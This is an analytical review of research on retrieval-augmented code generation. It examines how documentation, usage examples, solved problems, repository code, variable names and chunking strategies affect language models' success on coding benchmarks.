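The same caution applies to the result for Pandas, a popular library. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 139 Pandas functions, and the average rose from 56% with no documents to 80% with five retrieved documents and 91% with only the right one. In CodeRAG-Bench, documentation for popular libraries lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score, but those pages did not contain the solutions. So the Pandas gain is not evidence that a model needs documentation for a library it already knows.

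### What each part of a document contributes

Deleting the example code lowered scores by far the most. With five retrieved documents, Qwen-32B solved 66% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the library. Without the examples, it solved 22% to 39%. With no documents, it solved about a quarter of the tasks on Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas, so deleting the examples removed most of the gain from retrieval. Deleting the parameter list changed no model's average by more than about 3% of its score, and deleting the description lowered it by at most 10%.

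Much of that drop came from the search step. The examples shared whole lines with the tasks, and without them, none of the three search methods ranked the right document in the top five for more than 33% of tasks. When Qwen-32B received the right document directly, deleting the example lowered its score from 79–90% to 56–84%. Even this smaller loss overstates the value of an ordinary example, because the deleted text included the answer.

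A later benchmark gives a better measure. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, collected functions that 21 Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023. GPT-5-mini wrote usage examples from the documentation and then wrote new tasks. For each model they tested, Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks that it had failed three times out of three without help. That left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions for Qwen-7B. A program passed if it ran without error and its calls to the function matched those of a reference solution. These are Qwen-7B's scores when the prompt contained information about the right function only:

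| Information in the prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Prose explanation | 3.2 |
| Name | 20.4 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5 |
| Everything | 71.4 |

The near-worthless result for prose is misleading because an explanation of how a function works may not include the function's name. With prose alone, only 14% of Qwen-7B's programs contained a call to the function. In a fairer test, where the model already had the name and parameters, prose raised the score from 43.0% to 46.9%, and examples raised it to 69.5%.

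The examples also had an advantage because GPT-5-mini had used them to write the tasks. To measure this advantage, Liu and colleagues generated new examples that had not been used to build the benchmark. On the 1,617 tasks they could compare, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% with the original examples to 61.0% with the new ones. This was still 16.5 points higher than the 44.5% scored with names and parameters. This result is stronger evidence for examples than the deletion test on the four libraries, because the new examples were not the source of the answers.

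Functions that had changed were an exception. For them, the fresh examples scored 8 points below the names and parameters, and the two together scored 15 points above the examples alone. An example can be correct for the new version of a library without using the new argument.

Some systems already shorten documentation similarly. For example, the system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) extracts import lines and short usage snippets from official pages before the model writes any code.

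### Errors planted in the documentation

Real documentation contains mistakes, so Chen and colleagues added some. They put `func_` in front of a function's name or replaced the name with a synonym, either in the prose and parameter list or in the example code. They also added parameters that do not exist and renamed the real ones, in the prose and parameter list only. The table gives the relative change in tasks solved with five retrieved documents, averaged over the four libraries:

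| Planted error | Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `func_` added to the name in the prose | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| `func_` added to the name in the example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| Synonym for the name in the prose | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
| Synonym for the name in the example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Invented parameter | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
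| Renamed parameters | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models can tolerate mild errors. This holds for most rows, but each error affected only one part of an otherwise correct document. For example, an invented `beta` parameter for `ivy.add` does little harm when the example below it still shows the right call, which was also the answer to the task.

When the example code contained a slightly wrong name, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-7B lost more than a third of their correct answers on the less common libraries, which are the ones people need documentation for. On Pandas, GPT-4o-mini lost 1% and Qwen-7B lost 20%, presumably because the models already knew the real names. Chen and colleagues advise checking the example code with particular care.

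### Keyword search and requests in plain language

BM25 ranked the right document in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, depending on the library and the edited version of the documents, excluding versions without examples. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 21% to 72%, and GTE-Qwen2-7B, an open embedding model, did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that code is concise and structured, so matching it literally works better than compressing its meaning into a list of numbers.

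The design of the test probably explains more of the result. The query and the right document shared several lines, including the numbers in the arrays, and BM25 favors exact matches. In a later test on Ivy, where the documents and the tasks used different examples, BM25's recall dropped a lot, to about the same level as that of OpenAI's model.

People also usually ask for code in words. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each Polars example into a plain-language request, and the models then wrote the whole snippet. BM25 did the searching. The scores are averages over the four models:

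| Documents | Recall@5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.4% |
| Complete | 0.31 | 42.7% |
| Without the example | 0.33 | 27.7% |
| Without the parameter list | 0.23 | 39.4% |
| Without the description | 0.15 | 32.5% |

Retrieval doubled the share of tasks solved, even though the search found the right document less than a third of the time. If the models solved 21.4% of the tasks when the search failed, the same as their average without documents, they must have solved about 90% when it succeeded, since 0.31 × 0.90 + 0.69 × 0.214 ≈ 0.43. The same assumption gives about 40% when the search found the right document but the document had no example. These estimates are rough, because the tasks on which the search failed may have been harder or easier than the rest.

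When the query was code, the example made the document easy to find. When the query was a request in words, BM25 relied on the description instead. In that case, deleting the example slightly improved the search but removed most of the benefit to the program. The document again contained the answer, and GPT-4o had read all of it when writing the request, so a real user's wording would probably match it less well.

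### Examples that do not match the task

In ordinary use, a retrieved example shows the right function doing something a little different from what the programmer wants. Chen and colleagues could test this only on Ivy, the one library of the four with several examples for more than 100 functions. They took 133 of those functions and gave each document an example whose output differed from the task's. Because the search was now so poor, they put the right document straight into the prompt. They also added a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

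| Model | No document | Whole document | Example deleted | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Even when the answer was no longer in the prompt, the whole document still helped every model, by 22 to 35 points. That makes this the most useful figure in the study for anyone deciding whether to supply documentation, though it assumes the search always finds the right document.

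Deleting the example had badly hurt performance before, but now it improved the results of four of the five models. Chen and colleagues read the failed programs and found that the models often overlooked the differences between the example and the task and copied the wrong usage.

After the deletion, Qwen-7B gained 16 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 14, GPT-4o-mini 5 and Qwen-32B 1, while the reasoning model lost 2. Chen and colleagues cite the reasoning model as evidence that reasoning helps a model adapt an example, and they saw it do this in its written steps. Its score adds little to that, because a difference of two tasks in 133 could easily be chance. The mismatched examples clearly hurt the two weaker models but made almost no difference to the two with 32 billion parameters.

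The last two columns also show that every model did better with the description and parameter list than with the example alone, by 7 to 18 points, which reverses the earlier ranking of examples and prose. Prose may help more than usual on Ivy, because a model that knows PyTorch can guess how to call a similar function once it has the name. On the new functions in NovelAPIBench, where such guesses are harder, even fresh examples helped more than names and parameters. NovelAPIBench's documents also averaged 2.5 examples per function, while each Ivy document had one.

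The average may understate the harm in some cases. Chen and colleagues counted an example as different if its output differed, so an example with the same arguments but different numbers in the arrays would qualify, even though it could hardly mislead anyone.

One of their cases shows what a real mismatch does. The function `ivy.conv1d_transpose` performs a transposed convolution, an operation used in neural networks, and takes a stride (a step size) and a padding mode among its arguments. The calls were:

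| | Call |
|---|---|
| Example in the document | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 1, 'VALID', out=x)` |
| Correct answer | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')` |
| Qwen-32B's answer | `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, strides=2, padding='VALID')` |

Qwen-32B changed the stride from 1 to 2, as the task required, but kept `'VALID'` from the example. It also passed the stride by name, which the function does not allow and the description had ruled out. When Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with `'VALID'` and two with `'SAME'`, Qwen-32B wrote the correct call. They recommend that documentation include examples with more combinations of parameters. This sensible advice rests on one case, and they did not measure how often extra examples help.

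### Failures after a successful search

The models in the main experiments failed some tasks even when the right document was among the five retrieved, most often because they called the wrong function. One Polars task needed `starts_with`. BM25 retrieved the document for that function, the one for `ends_with` and three others, and Qwen-32B used `ends_with`. The model solved the task when the `starts_with` document was the only one in the prompt.

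The models made other errors even when the prompt contained no competing document. One task needed `s.rolling_quantile(quantile=0.33, window_size=3)`, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite added a third argument, `min_periods=1`, and got the wrong result. Models also misused functions with many parameters. The Polars function `ewm_std` has eight, and Qwen-32B set `span` when the task called for `com`, although the example in the document used `com`. None of the models could use this function correctly.

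Models also pass wrong arguments to libraries that have changed, even when they have the new documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that structured documentation improved results more than a larger model or prompts that ask for reasoning, but wrong parameters and invented behaviour still caused 42.6% of runtime failures. In one of these, the model passed a SciPy function a nonexistent integration rule, `genz-malek`.

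Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost even when the search finds the right function. When examples were the only information, the search found at least part of that function's entry for 77.9% of tasks. On those tasks, Qwen-7B solved 57.0% with the five retrieved chunks and 70.3% with only the right function's examples. When the search missed, the model solved 1.6%. Other functions in the retrieved chunks may explain some of the 13-point gap. The researchers also split longer entries into 512-word windows and counted the search as successful if it retrieved any one of them, so the model may sometimes have lost accuracy because it saw only part of the right entry.

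All the tasks in the March 2025 study needed one library call, and programs that need several are much harder. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 356 tasks for two libraries first released in 2024. Tasks for ndonnx, an array library, need between four and five functions on average, and those for numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics cards, need nearly seven. The researchers gave the models the exact specifications of every required function and nothing irrelevant. This raised the score of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 only from 27% to 38% on ndonnx and from 30% to 39% on numba-cuda. Qwen-7B's score rose from 23% to 53% on ndonnx and from 16% to 25% on numba-cuda.

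The errors were often simple. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion parameters multiplied an array without first converting it to the library's own type, even though the specification required this. In another, it called `where` with one argument when the specification listed three. Zhang and colleagues also tried retrieving solved tasks as usage examples. For Qwen-7B, these worked better than the specifications on numba-cuda (31% against 25%) but worse on ndonnx (42% against 53%). The comparison favours the specifications because they did not have to be searched for.

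Retrieval can also break a task that the model would otherwise have solved. Chen and colleagues found that this happened on about 4% of all 1,017 tasks for both Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, while retrieval fixed 45% and 47% respectively. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's scores imply that it had solved only about 150 tasks without documents, so the 40 that retrieval broke were more than a quarter of those.

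That figure also comes from tasks that all needed the library, whereas a coding assistant connected to a company's documentation receives many requests that don't need it. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by retrieving numba-cuda documentation for the HumanEval problems, which need only ordinary Python, and Qwen-7B's score fell from 85% to 59%. In one case, with the retrieved documentation in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B tried to use a graphics card to check whether all the keys in a dictionary were in the same case.

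## Solved problems and repository code as examples

Library documentation gives a model specific information, such as a function's name or the arguments it accepts. A solved problem could instead show a method that also works on the next problem. *What Builds Effective In-Context Examples for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can use examples this way. The team later added tasks from real software projects and published the study at the ISSTA conference in October 2026 as *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* Three of the four authors had also worked on the study of less common libraries.

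### Two sets of tasks

One set has 362 questions from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise algorithm problems. Each question describes the input and the expected result, gives the function's name and needs no outside library. The models answered every question in both Python and Java. The other set has 1,427 tasks from DevEval, a benchmark built from real Python repositories. In these tasks, the new function has to work with the rest of its project.

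Li and colleagues used four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5, while the earlier tests on less common libraries used the coding versions.

For the LeetCode questions, the example database held 2,659 solved problems in Python and 2,353 in Java. The researchers chose examples by searching the question texts with BM25 or one of three open embedding models (GIST-large, Jina-v2-code and CodeSage-small), or by picking questions with the same LeetCode algorithm tags. As a control, they picked questions at random. The prompt contained one or five examples, each with its question and a correct solution.

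The researchers removed the target question and its solution from the database so that no search could return the answer. In a separate run, they put the answer into the prompt to measure the most the models could gain. For DevEval, the search returned code from the same project as the task.

### Similar solved problems did not help

On LeetCode, none of the five methods did significantly better than giving the model no examples. These are the percentages of questions solved in Python, where the ranges cover all five methods with one and five examples:

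| Model | No examples | Similar problems | Random problems (one / five) | The answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 55.3 | 52.5–56.6 | 51.4 / 53.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8 | 39.8–42.5 | 41.7 / 38.4 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.9 | 26.8–29.8 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 38.4 | 31.2–37.0 | 36.7 / 32.0 | 86.5 |

The five methods, two numbers of examples, four models and two languages make 80 combinations. The model did worse with examples than without them in 67 combinations, equally well in two and better in 11. Nine of the 11 improvements were GPT-4o-mini's Python results. The largest gain was 10 questions out of 362, whereas DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 31 fewer questions in Java when it received five examples with the same algorithm tags.

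This result agrees with the small LiveCodeBench test in CodeRAG-Bench, where solved problems made no difference to GPT-3.5-turbo. It is much stronger evidence because it covers four models, two languages and several ways of choosing examples.

Poor search could have caused the failure, since two problems can share a story and need different algorithms. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a gift shop. Finding the most expensive gift within a budget takes a binary search through the sorted prices, while choosing a set of gifts with the highest total price within the budget is a knapsack problem. A question about picking the strongest safe energy crystal for a spaceship has the same solution as the single-gift question but shares hardly any words with it. When the researchers rewrote problems with new stories and searched for the rewritten versions,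 BM25's first result was correct only 13% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore took examples from the similar questions that LeetCode lists for many of its problems, instead of using a text search. Similar questions with public solutions were available for 198 of the Python tasks and 188 of the Java tasks. With one such question as the example, the four models' results improved in four of the eight combinations of model and language and got worse in the other four. The biggest gain was four questions and the biggest loss was ten.

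They also searched for solutions whose code resembled the correct answer, using CodeBLEU, a score that combines textual overlap with structural similarity. No real system could do this, because it would need the correct answer first. Even so, the models did worse than with no examples in 15 of 16 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar-looking programs can use different methods. The questions that LeetCode lists are a fairer test of whether the models can apply a related solution.

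In one of the study's own illustrations, the retrieved question is the target question in different words. Both questions require the programmer to remove the largest number from each row of a table, add the largest of those numbers to a score and repeat until the table is empty, so the retrieved solution also answers the target question. Excluding the target question from the database had not removed every near-copy of it. Such leakage should have raised the scores, which makes the lack of any overall gain more convincing.

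Li and colleagues found that the LeetCode programs had become no more similar to the example code, which suggests that the models were not borrowing methods from the examples.

The models may have seen some of the older LeetCode questions during training. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers split the questions by each model's training cutoff, and the experimental conditions ranked in nearly the same order for questions from before and after it. The check is weak evidence about the small differences between search methods, because some conditions put the answer in the prompt, and the very large gains in those runs would produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

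### Code from the same project did help

On 1,427 DevEval tasks, Qwen-32B solved 15.2% without examples, 16.8% with random code and 36.8% with code retrieved from the project. Random code added about 23 solved tasks and retrieved project code about 308, so the gain cannot come simply from having more code in the prompt.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each kind of task leaves out. A LeetCode question contains every fact the programmer needs, and the hard part is thinking of a method. A function in a repository may be easy to write but depend on details that its description doesn't mention, such as its input and output format, the project's existing helper functions, and their namespaces (the module paths through which Python code refers to them). They argue that examples help by supplying such details, and that the models they tested did not learn solution methods from the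 examples.

Suppose a model has to write a function that loads a user's settings. Any competent programmer could write one, but the project may already have a helper called `read_config`, and other functions in the project may expect the settings as a dictionary with particular keys. A neighbouring function that loads something else would be useful because it would show both facts, even if its logic had nothing to do with the new task.

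Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers added facts of this kind to the examples that BM25 had found. The examples stayed the same, so any change in the score must have come from the added facts. In the other, they tested the role of namespaces separately.

The result also fits CodeRAG-Bench, where snippets from the right repository nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on RepoEval and public tutorials lowered it. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, presented at ICSE 2026, compared different kinds of repository information on two benchmarks. The code surrounding the task and information about functions the model might need to call both helped significantly, but code that merely resembled the target often acted as noise and lowered results by up to 15%. A similar-looking function from the same project is therefore worth adding if it shows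 a helper or data format that the task needs, which resemblance alone doesn't guarantee.

Unit tests complicate the DevEval result. A repository usually contains tests that call a function with particular inputs and check what it returns. If the search retrieves the tests for the missing function, the model can read some of the expected results before it writes any code, and it might then write a program that passes those tests without implementing everything the function should do. Even if it doesn't do this, the tests show the exact input and output formats, which Li and colleagues consider among the most useful facts.

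They checked this on 586 tasks with the tests hidden from the model, so any gain there has to come from other project code rather than from reading the expected results. They still attribute the improvement to required functions, variables and meaningful names. But the rise to 36.8% was measured on the full set of 1,427 tasks, so it is best treated as an upper estimate for someone writing a new function that has no tests yet. A programmer who writes the tests first could reasonably give them to the model.

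Memorisation is a smaller concern here. Li and colleagues point out that DevEval appeared in May 2024, after all four models' training cutoffs. Some of the repositories may have been public before then, so the models could still have seen the code. But a model that remembered these functions well would probably have solved more than 15% of the tasks unaided.

### Studies in which solved problems helped

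Other researchers have reported gains from solved contest problems. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) reported the largest gains in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, using 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 8.7% without examples and 14.3% with two other solved olympiad problems in the prompt, a gain of about 17 problems. GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.6% to 5.5% with one solved problem.

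Unlike the LeetCode examples, each of theirs contained an explanation of the solution in English as well as the code. Li and colleagues had deleted all comments from their LeetCode solutions because the comments often amounted to a detailed tutorial, which they thought would be rare in practical code. That was reasonable for their purpose, but they therefore tested only bare solutions, and their results do not rule out that a model can learn a method from a solution that explains it.

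Shi and colleagues also searched differently. The model wrote a draft solution, and BM25 then searched with both the problem and the draft, which could include the name of an algorithm that was missing from the problem's story. When they searched a textbook on competitive programming instead of the solved problems, GPT-4 reached only 10.3%. With both a chapter and solved problems, it reached 12.5%, less than with the solved problems alone. The researchers suggest that the long chapters made the prompt harder to use.

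The main comparison had no run with random solved problems, so some of the gain may come from seeing correctly formatted programs. The reported results also use the number of examples that worked best with each model, which may slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval. Still, GPT-3.5 solved about nine times as many problems as before, and neither limitation easily explains such a large increase.

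In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) compared similar solved problems with random ones as examples. They used 81 problems from the CodeContests benchmark for which an embedding search found at least one sufficiently similar solved problem, and gave six models up to three such examples. The models solved an average of 17.9% of the problems with no examples, 17.3% with random ones and 20.4% with similar ones.

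That is 87, 84 and 99 correct programs out of 486. Every model improved, but only by one to three problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 and by far the strongest of the six, went from 50 to 52. Baggio and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but they report no significance test, and two extra problems could easily be due to chance. It is mildly encouraging that all six models improved, although they all attempted the same 81 problems.

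The gains reported in *Beyond the Surface* mostly disappear when the problems are added up. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors trained a search model called SolveRank to find problems with the same underlying solution, and they tested it on 342 contest problems. These are the numbers that GPT-4o solved, calculated from the published percentages:

| Examples | Easy (222) | Medium (84) | Hard (36) | Total |
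|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 31 | 5 | 214 |
| Random | 161 | 36 | 4 | 201 |
| BM25 | 166 | 38 | 4 | 208 |
| SolveRank | 171 | 37 | 6 | 214 |

With SolveRank's examples, GPT-4o solved seven more medium and hard problems but seven fewer easy ones, so the total did not change. The apparent advantage on the hardest problems, 16.7% against 13.9%, comes from a single problem. On medium problems, GPT-4o solved five more with random examples and six more with SolveRank's, so well-chosen solutions probably did little to teach it the right algorithm.

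Consistent with this, every search method lowered GPT-4o's score on easy problems, and random examples lowered it most. Searching only when the model seems to need help, as Jain and colleagues did with documentation, might avoid those losses.

Models can follow the right method for a problem when someone describes it. In one of the LeetCode experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the code of the correct answer with pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps. Qwen-32B then solved 87.0% of the Python questions, compared with 55.3% unaided. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a few targeted hints by a person, solved 13 of 15 problems that no model had solved with any other technique. GPT-3.5 solved none of them with hints.

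So the difficulty seems to be working out what a solution to one problem implies for another. The LeetCode prompt may have made this harder because it described the examples as using similar algorithms but included no instruction to work out what the problems had in common before writing code. Reasoning models do more of this without being instructed to, but DeepSeek-R1 is the only one in these studies, and its gain of two problems is inconclusive. None of the studies tested a model from 2026.

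### Variable names

Li and colleagues also studied which features of example code matter. They gave the models the correct LeetCode answer as the example, altered one feature at a time, and counted how many questions the models still solved. Changing only names left the program's behaviour intact, so a model that understood the code could still have copied its logic.

In some tests, they replaced names with numbered labels such as `var0` and `function0`. In others, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote new names for the variables, either short and precise or about three words long. The researchers also tried names that are common in Python but say nothing true about the variable's purpose. These are the percentages of Python questions solved:

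| Names in the example | Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 78.5 | 63.5 | 86.5 |
| Precise variable names | 98.6 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Long variable names | 96.4 | 70.4 | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Numbered functions | 96.7 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 82.9 |
| Numbered variables | 93.1 | 61.9 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| Numbered functions and variables | 89.2 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 55.5 |
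| Common but unrelated variable names | 85.6 | 56.1 | 37.3 | 60.5 |
| No example | 55.3 | 39.8 | 30.9 | 38.4 |

Qwen-7B had the largest loss, about 31 points, when both functions and variables had numbered names. Renaming only the variables lowered its score by 23.5 points in Python and 26.5 in Java. Renaming only the functions had less effect, probably because the question already gives the name of the function to write.

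Qwen-32B was much less sensitive to variable names. Numbered variables lowered its score by 5.5 points in Python and by less than one point in Java. Stronger models may therefore lose little from poor names, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

The layout of the code generally mattered less than the names. Removing all indentation makes most Python programs invalid, but it lowered the models' scores by at most about four points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite even scored 79.0% instead of 63.5% when the example was a plain list of code tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that this format may resemble something in the model's training data, but they did not test this.

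GPT-4o-mini's answers to one question show that changing an example's variable names and changing its layout can have different effects. The task gives a grid of match results, with a 1 wherever the row's team is stronger than the column's team, and asks for the strongest team. The correct program looks for the row that adds up to `n - 1`, because the strongest team beats every other team. When the example had numbered variables, GPT-4o-mini looked for a row that adds up to 0, which belongs to the team that beats nobody. When the example was a list of tokens with the original names, it wrote the correct program.

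In Python, all four models scored lower with common but unrelated variable names than with meaningless numbered ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites the same pattern in older models that analysed code, which made more errors with misleading names than with random strings. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

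Names may have this effect because models use them to recognise a program and then rely on what they remember about it. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that had to predict the output of a Java program containing a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model applied the well-known formula instead of following the code.

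*When Names Disappear* (2025) found that most of the models it tested became at least ten points worse at predicting a program's output when the names in the code were obscured. With the original names, models sometimes gave the output from an older version of the test, even though the correct output had changed. This happened much less often with obscured names, which suggests that the original names had helped the models recall memorised results.

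Li and colleagues recommend that people who write tutorials or prepare an example database use clear, descriptive names, and suggest renaming variables in code that lacks them. In Python, every model did better with short, precise names than with long ones. The results give no reason to rewrite names that are already good, because the precise replacements scored about the same as the originals for three of the four models. The most urgent names to fix are probably those that have become wrong as the code changed.

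It is uncertain how much good names would help in ordinary use, because these examples contained the answer and the names helped the models recognise and reuse it. When an example only resembles the task, familiar names could also make a model more likely to copy the wrong code. In CodeRAG-Bench, the shared names `s1` and `s2` led a model to an image-processing function.

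## One tutorial collection cut up in different ways

In CodeRAG-Bench, splitting tutorials into chunks before the search removed most of the harm caused by retrieving whole pages, but the results were no better than with no retrieval. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (January 2026), Seddik, Seddik and colleagues split the same collection more elaborately, turning 76,600 Python tutorials into short labelled fields. They also divided a separate collection of Python code along its syntax, and had a program choose between code written with and without retrieval.

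The main tests used five open models from 2023 and 2024. CodeLlama-7B, CodeLlama-13B, StarCoder2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B specialise in code, while Llama3.1-8B is a general-purpose model. Each model generated one program per task in HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions.

### Splitting code by its syntax

The code collection, PythonAlpaca, contains 143,000 Python questions with answers. Seddik and colleagues extracted 115,000 functions from it and parsed each into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code are nested. A loop, for example, sits above the statements inside it. They stored each function whole, along with a separate entry for each of its `if`, `for`, `while`, `try` and `with` blocks, linked to the block or function that contains it. They call this structure a programming knowledge graph.

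When a request arrives, the system embeds it and finds the one function or block with the highest cosine similarity. It then prunes the result by trying to remove each branch, meaning an inner block with everything inside it. If $q$ is the request, $G$ the retrieved code, $T_u$ the branch that starts at inner block $u$, and $E$ the embedding model, the branch to remove is

$$u^*=\arg\max_{u}\ \cos\big(E(q),\,E(G\setminus T_u)\big)$$

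The system removes whichever branch leaves the remaining code closest to the request. In one example, the task was to count "boring" sentences, which start with "I", and the search found a function that counts both boring and exciting ones. The function matched the request better without the branch for exciting sentences, so the model received that version. The formula doesn't include the complete code as an option, so as written it always removes one branch if there are any, even when all of them are useful.

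An earlier version of the study, by Saberi and Fard, tests the effect of removing this step on HumanEval. With retrieved blocks, the five models solved an average of 50.6% of the problems without pruning and 55.0% with it. Half of that gain came from DeepSeek-Coder, which rose from 57% to 68% but had solved 70% with nothing retrieved. The other four models gained between one and four points.

### Turning tutorials into labelled fields

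Prose has no syntax tree, so Seddik and colleagues had a language model, Gemma2-9B, convert each tutorial into JSON, a format of named fields that can contain further fields. They stored the content of each innermost field together with the names of all the fields above it. For example, a tutorial on CSV files might produce an entry with the path `csv_files/writing/without_header` and the value `df.to_csv("out.csv", header=False)`. The path records the topic of the code, as headings do in a tutorial. The conversion produced 288,583 entries, an average of fewer than four per tutorial.

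The model received only the closest entry for each request. The system did not follow the links between fields, so the tutorial results test the use of short labelled excerpts rather than the graph. The researchers checked that Gemma2-9B had produced valid JSON but did not report checking whether it had preserved the tutorials' code and explanations.

These are the average percentages of tasks that the five models solved:

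| Retrieved text | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Whole tutorial, BM25 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| Whole tutorial, embeddings | 50.8 | 41.2 |
| One labelled field, embeddings | 53.2 | 48.8 |

The last two rows use the same embedding model. Fields scored 2.4 points higher than whole tutorials on HumanEval and 7.6 points higher on MBPP, but they were also much shorter, and another language model had rewritten them. The study didn't compare them with plain chunks of the same length, so it is unclear whether the labels helped.

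The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | HumanEval, nothing retrieved | HumanEval, one field | MBPP, nothing retrieved | MBPP, one field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 33 | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42 | 41 | 44 | 45 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55 | 63 | 43 | 51 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 45 | 61 | 46 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 70 | 65 | 56 | 57 |

Most of the average gain on HumanEval came from StarCoder2. The other four models gained 1.3 points on average, or about two problems out of 164. StarCoder2's gain is hard to interpret because its unaided scores seem to depend heavily on the test setup. CodeRAG-Bench reported much lower unaided scores for it on both benchmarks.

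The gains on MBPP are smaller but more consistent, with all five models improving. Seddik and colleagues argue that their results need no statistical tests because each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. That rules out random variation between runs, but a different set of problems could still give a different result, especially where the gain is only one point.

They also conclude that general-purpose models benefit more from tutorials and code models more from code. But only one of the five models, Llama3.1-8B, is general-purpose, and StarCoder2, a code model, gained slightly more on HumanEval from tutorials than from code blocks.

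DeepSeek-Coder did worse on HumanEval with every kind of retrieved text. The researchers suggest that it may not have learned to use added context, though they later caution against accepting this explanation without more evidence. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on its own tasks, where retrieved examples helped DeepSeekCoder with Python and could lower StarCoder's scores. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-Coder had the highest score of the five models without retrieval, so it had the least to gain.

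### Whole answers, functions and blocks

The code collection gave a clearer comparison of chunk sizes. These are again averages over the five open models:

| Retrieved text | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Whole question and answer, BM25 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| Whole question and answer, embeddings | 50.0 | 32.2 |
| Function, BM25 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Function, embeddings | 52.8 | 41.8 |
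| Block, embeddings | 55.0 | 48.2 |

Retrieving whole question-and-answer pairs with BM25 lowered scores by 14.2 points on HumanEval and 10.2 on MBPP, and every model did worse on both benchmarks. Blocks did best on average, but much of their advantage over functions on MBPP came from StarCoder2, which solved 29% of the problems with functions and 51% with blocks. For the other four models, the average advantage was 2.5 points.

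Blocks may do well partly because they are short. They added an average of 87 tokens to CodeLlama's HumanEval prompts, compared with 188 for functions and 349 for the whole pairs that the embedding search found. In CodeRAG-Bench, shorter retrieved text also often did less harm. The researchers did not test random blocks, which would have separated the benefit of relevant code from that of a short prompt.

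The study's two worked examples also raise doubts about how the blocks helped. In one, DeepSeek-Coder had to write `next_smallest`, which returns the second-smallest element of a list, or `None` if there isn't one. Without retrieval, it sorted the list and returned the second item, which is wrong for `[1, 1]`. With retrieval, it received a block that contained the whole body of a correct solution, including a variable named `next_smallest`. This is leakage, and Seddik and colleagues do not describe removing benchmark problems from either collection. CodeRAG-Bench found that many of the tutorials also discuss HumanEval problems.

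The other example is about a hungry rabbit that needs a certain number of carrots and may run out. Without retrieval, StarCoder2 wrote a program that ignored the case where too few carrots remain. With retrieval, it handled that case correctly, but the retrieved block calculates the weights of two boxes and contains no conditions. The block can hardly have taught the model the missing step, so changing the prompt may have been enough to produce a different program, which happened to be correct.

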